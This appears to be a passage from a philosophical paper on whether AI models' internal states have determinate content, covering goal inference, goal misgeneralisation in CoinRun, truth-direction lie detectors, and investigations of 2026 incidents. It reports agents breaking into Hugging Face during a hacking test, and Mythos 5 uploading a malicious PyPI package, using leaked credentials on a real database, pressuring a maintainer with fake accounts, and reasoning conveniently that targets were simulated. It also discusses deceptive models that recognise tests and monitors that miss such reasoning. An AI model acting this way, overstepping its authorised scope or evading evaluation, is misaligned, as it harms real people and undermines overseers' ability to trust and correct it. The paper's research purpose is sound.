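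So far, the problem is a lack of evidence, not indeterminacy, as with Arvan's model that gives true answers until a certain date. The reporter's weights already determine what answer it will give about the diamond. Researchers might predict that answer by finding out whether the reporter uses the part of the model that tracks the diamond or calculates what the camera would show.

The definition of the direct translator raises the problem of indeterminacy because it assumes that the model's state has content to translate. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that every question refers to one of those variables. They admit that without this assumption, it is unclear what an honest answer would be. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes the core difficulty as the mapping between an AI's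 model of the world and a human's.

Suppose the model tracks whether there is a diamond in the case, but not which diamond it is. During training, the only diamond ever put there is the owner's. One reporter translates the model's state as "there is a diamond in the case", and another translates it as "the owner's diamond is in the case". If a thief swaps the stone for an identical one, the first report is true and the second is false. The second could still be a correct translation, because the model itself might be mistaken. If we knew every weight, we could predict how each reporter would describe the swap. To decide which one reports what the model believes, we would also need a theory of content, and that theory might imply that neither translation is uniquely correct. The developers could avoid the problem here by asking only whether the case contains a diamond, but they would first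 have to notice that the model doesn't distinguish one diamond from another.

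## Can we say what a model wants?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that its answer is wrong and that she has a PhD in the subject, and the chatbot switches to her answer. Perhaps it wants to please her, or perhaps it wants to be accurate but trusts people with PhDs too much. A system's behaviour depends on its beliefs and reasoning ability as well as its goals, so the same behaviour can fit several goals. Since at least 2000, researchers have studied mathematically how to infer goals from behaviour, mostly in the hope of teaching machines what people want.

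### Many rewards, one policy

In this work, a goal is a *reward function* *R*, which gives a number to each action in each state of the world. A *policy* π determines which action the agent takes in each state. The value of a policy, starting from state *s*, is the total reward the agent can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V_R^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad s_0 = s$$

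Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. A policy is *optimal* for *R* if no other policy has a higher value from any state. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the task of finding the reward function behind a given policy, but usually many reward functions make the same policy optimal.

Suppose a robot can be in a hall or at its charging dock, and at each step it can stay or move to the other place. It always goes to the dock and stays there. This policy is optimal for all three of these reward functions:

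| State and action | Being docked | Arriving at the dock | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall, move | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dock, stay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dock, move | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Even if the robot values arriving, it does better to stay at the dock than to leave and arrive again. With γ = 0.9, leaving and coming straight back is worth −1 + 0.9 = −0.1.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh distinguished two kinds of ambiguity here. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, changes nothing about which policies are better. The difference between being docked and arriving is more substantial, but a new environment can reveal it. If someone installed a conveyor belt that carried the robot back to the hall at no cost, a robot that valued arriving would ride it again and again, and a robot that valued being docked would ignore it. Observing an optimal agent in enough environments removes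 this sort of ambiguity, so it is only underdetermination. (No observation can exclude the column of zeros, because every policy is optimal for an agent that values nothing.)

### Rational, anti-rational or indifferent

Real agents are not optimal. A beginner who loses at chess probably wanted to win and played badly, but she might have wanted to lose and played well. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) therefore splits an agent into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the agent's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the agent's policy.

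Every reward function fits, given a suitable planner. For the robot, one pair consists of a rational planner and a reward for being docked. Another consists of an anti-rational planner, which always does the worst thing by its own lights, and a *penalty* for being docked. If −*p* is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

so the two pairs produce exactly the same behaviour. There is also an indifferent robot, which has no preferences and has "go to the dock and stay" built in. Watching the robot in more environments would not help to choose between these, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. The mistake could be costly too. Whatever a machine does on behalf of a person whose reward function is this uncertain, it can't rule out a reward function on which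 it does at least half as badly as the worst case.

One would normally choose among such rivals by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The indifferent pair is barely more complex than the policy, since it consists of the policy and an instruction to ignore all rewards. Reversing a sensible pair takes only two minus signs, so the anti-rational pair is about as simple as the sensible one.

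The pair we would endorse for a human being is probably more complicated than the indifferent one. It has to specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgments about what counts as irrational, which vary between cultures and even within one person. Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove that the sensible pair is more complicated, and their results assume a programming language that doesn't artificially favour one pair. But even if the sensible pair were as simple as its rivals, we couldn't use simplicity to choose between them.

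Additional assumptions can favour one explanation of behaviour over the others. A common one is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, with some random noise. This excludes the anti-rational and indifferent agents, but it handles systematic mistakes badly. If someone makes the same mistake every day, an observer who allows only for noise will conclude that she wants the result. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, because they concern what counts as reasonable and can't be deduced from behaviour alone. They infer that people must share many of these assumptions, since we often agree about what others want. Interpretationists would recognise them as versions of charity.

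### Looking inside

The result concerns behaviour, but a researcher can also examine how a network chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a case where this seems to help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house that only two particular cards could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She stays in. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the two cards. If we found that she ran a program that estimated her chance of winning from the cards and stayed in when it was above 50%, we would conclude that she wanted the money. If the program instead used Bob's manner to estimate her chance and stayed in when it was *below* 50%, we would conclude that she wanted him to win.

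As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, this works only if the variables in Alice's program mean what their names suggest. Suppose the number she estimates from Bob's manner is really the chance that *Bob* will win. Then Alice, whose program stays in when the number is low, wants money and takes confidence for bluffing. We have changed only our view of what one variable represents, but Alice now wants the opposite. So if there is no fact about what a system's states represent, looking inside it may not settle what it wants.

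I still would not take the anti-rational agent very seriously, because most of what we mean by wanting something is reliably bringing it about and finding new ways to do so when obstacles appear.

Milder biases are harder to rule out. The chatbot that deferred to the user with a PhD might want approval, or it might want accuracy but overrate credentials, and both explanations are reasonable. Researchers could show it many cases in which people with PhDs were wrong and see whether it stopped deferring, as an agent that wanted accuracy should.

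### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained networks on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The levels varied, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still dodged skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent but seems to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

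During training, the goals "get the coin", "go right" and "reach the wall" fitted the rewards equally well. Moving the coin distinguished the first goal from the other two. To distinguish "go right" from "reach the wall", Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there.

The network also has a part called the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to improve the actor, the part that chooses moves. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. So the actor behaved as though the goal was to go right, while the critic rated states as though the goal was to be at the wall. The network as a whole may have no single goal, although there is more reason to attribute the actor's goal to it, since the actor determines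 what the character does.

Did moving the coin reveal a goal the agent already had, or was no goal settled until then? The weights were fixed before the test, so there was already a fact about where the agent would run, as there was for Arvan's model that lies after a certain date. The result was also consistent across training runs with different random starting points, so the training process had settled the choice that the rewards left open.

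It is less clear that this disposition amounts to wanting to go right. Perhaps the agent wanted the coin, believed that coins are always at the end, and failed to recognise one anywhere else. But it went through the wall, past the place where the coin had always been, which counts against this explanation. Or perhaps it wanted nothing and had a built-in habit of moving right. Langosco and colleagues propose testing this by comparing how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost. But the result depends on how likely one thinks each goal is beforehand, which is again a normative assumption, and the calculation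 quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

The coin may have had a small influence on the agent's behavior. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that one agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent, and raises the question of whether the first agent was aiming for the coin or collecting it in passing. That agent could have got the coin more often only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

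More varied training makes it much more plausible that the agent wants the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later followed the coin wherever it was. We have good reason to say that such an agent wants the coin, because this predicts what it does in places where a goal of going right predicts something else.

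In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour therefore influenced its choice more than shape did, but this doesn't show that the agent made a mistake. Its training history fits both "reach lines" and "reach yellow things", much as the frog's history fits both flies and specks, so the choice counts as misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted it to reach lines.

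In another case, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and in training there were twice as many chests as keys. When researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key, although half of them were useless. It may have come to want keys for their own sake, or it may have wanted open chests and assumed that keys are always scarce. We could tell which if we knew what it believed about keys.

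### What competence reveals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that behaviour can reveal a great deal about an agent's model of its environment if we already know its goals. Inverse reinforcement learning uses an agent's policy and a model of the world to find its goal. Richens and colleagues use its policy and its goals to find a model of the world. They make three main assumptions:

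1. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the chances of moving between states do not change.
2. The agent sees the complete state of the environment and chooses its actions without randomness.
3. The agent accepts goals as instructions, including goals with up to *n* successive steps, and achieves each with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

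Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to another state. The agent's policy then determines an estimate of it, *P̂*, whose error is limited:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and at most 0.05 for goals of 201 steps. In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot might succeed either if a door opens on at most 30 of 100 pushes or if it opens on more than 30. A competent robot will pursue the likelier outcome, so its choice shows which of the two is likelier. Repeating this with other thresholds narrows down the probability that a push opens the door.

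The theorem does not cover an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy need not contain any information about these probabilities. However, in an artificial environment with 20 states, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even from agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to less general agents and to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

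This is a strong result about information, but it assumes the agent's goal, which is what we wanted to find out. The researchers specify the goal, and the theorem requires the agent to pursue it competently. An anti-rational robot would choose the less likely outcome, so applying the method to it would give badly wrong probabilities for the door. The theorem also doesn't cover the CoinRun agent, because nobody could instruct that agent to fetch the coin or run to the wall. Richens and colleagues add that their proof doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

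We also can't recover the world model first and then use it to work out the goal, because we needed the goal to recover the world model. With a person, we avoid this circularity by assuming that she mostly believes what she can see and mostly wants ordinary things. Two investigations in 2026 had to make similar judgments about AI agents.

### Why did OpenAI's agents break in?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder, OpenAI initially said the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, they read the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 records of the agents'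 reasoning, with a lot of help from AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

Within hours, before the attack began, the agents had discovered how to generate the answers. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got each answer and fail any agent that had cheated. They therefore had little use for stolen answers and good reason to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this was the main motive. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, adds that some agents gave other reasons for joining, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining shared credentials, and that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

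This is a convincing account of their immediate aim, and it depends on knowing what they believed. Without the false belief about the scorer, stealing answers would be the more natural explanation. Their ultimate aim is harder to identify. Each agent may have wanted a passing score for itself, but some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. That might show concern for the group, although some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances and may have thought they had little to lose. The evidence for these motives comes mostly from what the agents wrote, and the investigators did not try to explain how training had produced the motives. According to The Decoder, METR had called for investigations into that question soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

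### Mistaken, or indifferent?

The other incident happened the same month, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

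Mythos 5 had written that the people it was attacking were simulated characters in the test. If it believed this, it may have been careful about real people but mistaken about who was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) by replaying the incident in a simulation. They took a summary of the model's work from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether attacking would cause harm.

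After about four additions, the model usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But even after 16 additions, it attacked in every run. This is strong evidence that the attack wasn't a simple mistake, at least if the model's answers show what it believed when it acted. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs but not in the other 22, which suggests that the model was much more responsive to an instruction than to evidence of harm.

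Järviniemi and colleagues favour *motivated reasoning* as the explanation: the model reached convenient conclusions because those conclusions let it carry on with its task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also use. They identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes should sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Still, a model that had learned to expect simulations in tests would make one-sided mistakes without wanting any particular conclusion.

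The replays really were simulations, a weakness the researchers partly acknowledge. A model that noticed this could attack without being indifferent to real people. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it so often suspected a simulation. The gap between what the models said and what they did also depends on the question they were asked. Six of the seven models often attacked despite saying that this would cause real harm, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three.

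At least two descriptions remain possible. Mythos 5 may have believed throughout that the maintainer was real but cared more about finishing its task. Or it may have had no single belief about the maintainer, and treated them as real when answering questions and as simulated when working. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its training in good behaviour may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of the training to test this. Researchers with access to the model's activations could also check where "the maintainer is a real person" fell along the truth direction during the attack. A high reading would be evidence that the model was indifferent to the maintainer rather than mistaken about them, but only if the direction represents what the model takes to be true rather than what it would say if asked.

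## How much determinacy does alignment need?

Whether Mythos 5 was indifferent to the maintainer or mistaken about them may depend on what its internal states represent, and we have no agreed theory of content for determining that. Developers still have to decide whether to release such a model, retrain it or monitor it more closely. They can make many of these decisions without settling questions of content, because some disputes about content make no difference to what a model will do.

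### Three ways for attributions to compete

A *relabelling* changes what a network's states are about, but not what the network does or which of its states are true. Putnam's permutations are the standard example. If a critic says that a model's "Denver" state represents a cherry, and reinterprets its other states to match, every output, intervention result and error stays the same. Some fact may still favour Denver, such as the causal chain from the city to the training text. But examining the network alone would not reveal that fact, and no decision about what the model will do could depend on it.

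Two attributions have an *untested difference* if they fit every case so far but lead to different predictions elsewhere. "Get the coin" and "go right" had an untested difference until someone moved the coin, and Arvan's honest model and the one that lies after a certain date also have one. The weights already determine what the network will do in the new case, so there is a fact that settles such a dispute. Most safety decisions depend on differences of this sort.

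In a *disputed error*, two people agree about everything a network does and would do, including after further training, but disagree about which of its outputs are mistakes. For example, one might say that a network adds but gets nine answers wrong, while the other says that it computes a different function without error. Only a theory of what the network is supposed to do could settle this, and there may be no fact about that. Developers usually don't need to settle it, because they can judge outputs by their own standard. A bank that needs correct sums should reject the network under either description.

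Someone who says "this direction represents approval, not truth" is making a testable claim if they expect the direction to give high readings when raters miss a flaw. If both sides already agree on the readings in every case, the same statement expresses only a disagreement about which readings are errors.

### What five uses require

The table shows what each sort of dispute can change when people use attributions of content for safety.

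| Use | Relabelling | Untested difference | Disputed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour in new situations | Nothing | The prediction | Nothing |
| Detecting lies | Nothing about which statements raise an alarm | Which lies the detector misses | Whether a false statement counts as a lie |
| Changing behaviour by intervention | Nothing | What the edit does in new cases | Nothing, once developers say which outputs they want |
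| Checking goals before release | Nothing | Whether the model is safe to release | Whether a fault counts as a bad goal or a false belief |
| Judging whether a harmful act was a mistake or intended | Nothing about what the model would have done otherwise | Which repair is likely to work | How much blame the act deserves |

Developers might push a model along the truth direction to make its answers more accurate. If that direction follows raters' approval even where the raters are wrong, the push may make the model's answers less accurate in those cases, whatever the direction is called.

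Suppose one model's goal is approval, and another's is accuracy, but the second gives too much weight to credentials. If the two would behave identically in every situation, they are equally safe to release. In practice, they would probably behave differently in some situations, and developers should look for those.

### Detecting lies with the truth direction

Suppose a company raises an alarm whenever its coding model labels a program safe while the activation lies toward the false end of the truth direction. The model labels 1,000 programs safe. It has detected flaws in 100 of them, and human reviewers would catch 80 of these flaws and miss 20.

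A relabelling makes no difference here. Whatever a critic says the activations are about, the alarm goes off for the same programs.

The untested difference determines whether the detector adds anything to human review. If the direction follows truth, the alarm goes off for all 100 flawed programs. If it follows what reviewers would approve, the alarm goes off only for the 80 whose flaws reviewers would catch, and it misses the lies about the other 20. Tests that use only flaws the reviewers found can't distinguish these two cases. The company needs flaws that reviewers overlooked but the model can demonstrably find, perhaps because it exploits them when asked to attack the program. The weights determine whether the alarm goes off for those programs.

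The researchers disagree about an error if the reviewers missed a flaw, the model calls the program safe and the reading is high. If the state represents truth, this is an honest mistake. If it represents approval, the model may still have registered the flaw elsewhere. The company can check whether the model avoids running the program on its own files, or exploits the flaw later. If it does either, it probably had the information. If nothing the model would ever do depends on the flaw, it has no hidden information about the flaw that could cause harm later, and the company can treat the false statement as a lack of skill whichever researcher is right.

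### Would a relabelled model still be honest?

One objection to treating relabellings as harmless is that honesty depends on content, since an honest speaker says what she believes. If a model says "the diamond is gone" and a critic relabels the internal state behind this statement as being about a cherry, the model seems to say one thing and believe another. Every sincere report would then be dishonest.

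If the critic also relabels the model's words, the objection fails. Let *s* be the content of the statement and *b* the content of the belief. A permutation π never sends two contents to the same place, so

$$\pi(s) = \pi(b) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad s = b$$

and the model is honest in the same cases as before.

The critic could instead relabel only the internal states and leave the words alone, since the words plausibly get their meaning from a public language. The statement would then be about a diamond and the belief about a cherry. But if the critic permutes the objects separately in each possible situation, as Putnam did, the belief is still true in exactly the situations in which the statement is true, so someone who relies on the statement is no more likely to be misled than before. A detector can still separate these cases from those in which the model says "the diamond is still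 there" while holding the same belief. The critic has shown only that "honest" may be the wrong word for the first group. That could matter for whether we praise the model, but it doesn't affect whether we can rely on what it says.

A more drastic critic could swap truth and falsehood, and say that the same model is trying to lie but tells the truth because it gets every fact backwards. This description disagrees with the original about whether the model is in error, so it is more than a relabelling. It resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational agent, and there is as little reason to take it seriously. Even if it were correct, the model would be no more dangerous, because it would still tell the truth in all the same situations.

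### Was it a mistake?

Questions about belief are harder to avoid when a model has already done something harmful. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in August the UK AI Security Institute was not yet sure how far the agent in its incident had believed it was in a fictional test.

Anthropic faced the same question about a separate incident. The instructions for a hacking exercise stated that Mythos 5 had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a real company's database. In July, Anthropic said that the model had apparently believed its targets were part of a simulation. *An alignment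 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised this account in September and conceded that Anthropic had relied too heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment before it committed to the upload, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time with or without these signs. When the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although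 it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken, it should have attacked less as the evidence improved, and if it had simply been indifferent, the explicit statement shouldn't have stopped it. The philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance, which Friedman and Duede (2026) use in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, may fit better. To *accept* something is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may accept, for the length of a trial, that a client is innocent. Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas what someone accepts can depend on the task. Mythos 5 may have accepted that the internet was simulated while it was working on the exercise.

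Anthropic could learn something about how to prevent these incidents without choosing between these descriptions. Stronger hints that the internet was real would probably not have stopped Mythos 5 from uploading the package, but an unambiguous warning might well have. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model attacked significantly less often, so clearer information about authorisation might have helped.

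Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning includes the claim that the setting is simulated. This seems sensible, since they note that some models also produce this claim in real use.

### Behaviour or internals?

Friedman and Duede argue that researchers should base their conclusions about models on behaviour. They criticise the practice of finding an internal state and checking whether it has the features of a belief or a desire, and they borrow an analogy from neuroscience that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Like others, they worry that a truth probe might track expert opinion instead of truth. Current probes also seem too coarse to distinguish belief from acceptance. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the practical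 stakes and see what the model does.

They recommend *severe tests*, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false, and they want researchers to vary the prompts, the available tools and the preceding conversation. Some useful results of this kind don't require a theory of content. Geng and colleagues asked models for opinions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models read about or debated the subject, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. A developer can take precautions against such shifts without deciding whether the models believed anything.

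The best argument for looking inside is that a model may behave well because it knows that someone is testing it. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure flattery from a model's outputs and train against it, but a model that deceives strategically might subvert such measurements. Suppose a deceptive model recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves only in the rest. Its chance of passing 100 independent tests is

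$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so passing all of them is far from a severe test of honesty. If the model recognises every test by the same cue, running more tests with that cue doesn't help at all. Evidence from its activations that it had noticed the cue would be valuable. Goldstein and Levinstein make a related point, that we have less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but perfect access to their internals.

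At present, behaviour seems to provide the stronger evidence. In the PyPI incident, the replays and the copies' separate judgments did most to undermine the model's account of itself. Anthropic also translated the model's activations into English. Of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, 44 had translations suggesting the environment was real. The company treats this as weak evidence and trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most. But written reasoning can also mislead. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed this incident because the reasoning said the environment was simulated.

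The two approaches are closer than they look. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internals is worth pursuing and deny only that it matters most, while researchers who study internals need behaviour to find out what a state does. Both approaches can help with untested differences, but neither can settle a dispute over whether a network has made an error, because the two sides of that dispute already agree about all the behaviour and measurements.

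### Content that nobody can translate

A state might also have one definite content that no human language can express. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, call this *alien content*. They imagine a community in which people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data, and identifies a crucial factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor could be a known disease, but it could also cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so that people would struggle even to say what sort of thing the system had found.

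Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to cope. *Bridging* means finding a human concept that is close enough to the system's, and *integration* means acquiring the system's concept. We could easily define "gloobish" as "whatever the system picks out when its red light flashes", but this would give us a word without any understanding of what it applies to. To share the concept, we would have to stand in the right relation to the system or to the things it tracks, and it isn't clear what that relation is.

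In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund distinguishes several possibilities that this idea conflates. A system might have odd predicates like "grue", expressions that are neither names nor predicates, or sentences without truth conditions. Eklund thinks such languages are possible, but warns that examples can be less strange than they look. A sentence like "mortal senile wise" might just mean that something is mortal, senile and wise. Eklund doesn't count odd predicates as alien, because they belong to a familiar logical category, but they could cause trouble for alignment on their own.

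Suppose developers train a system to avoid harm, and it learns to avoid a category that includes stabbings, car crashes and sudden changes to someone's routine, but not slow poisoning. What it avoids could be fully determinate, and it would still look careful in most tests, perhaps even overcautious. If the category were too alien to describe, the developers couldn't write down where it differs from harm, and so wouldn't know which cases to test.

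Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can align their values. By contrast, *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that a system's motivations need not use human-like concepts, as long as they lead to safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually receives. That seems right about what safety requires, since a guide dog can keep its owner out of traffic without understanding traffic law. But developers also have to check that the behaviour will be safe, and they choose their tests using human concepts. The essay admits that its argument offers no extra reassurance about systems that only pretend to be aligned.

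Alien content may be a bigger problem for alignment than indeterminacy. If a direction might represent either truth or approval, cautious developers can plan for both and rely on a reading only when it would be reassuring under both interpretations. This strategy fails if the direction represents neither, but something the developers haven't considered. Researchers first probed the Othello network for the wrong labels, but they could find better ones because the game has simple rules and only three possible states for each square. Nobody has a comparable list of candidates for a model trained on a large share of everything people have written.
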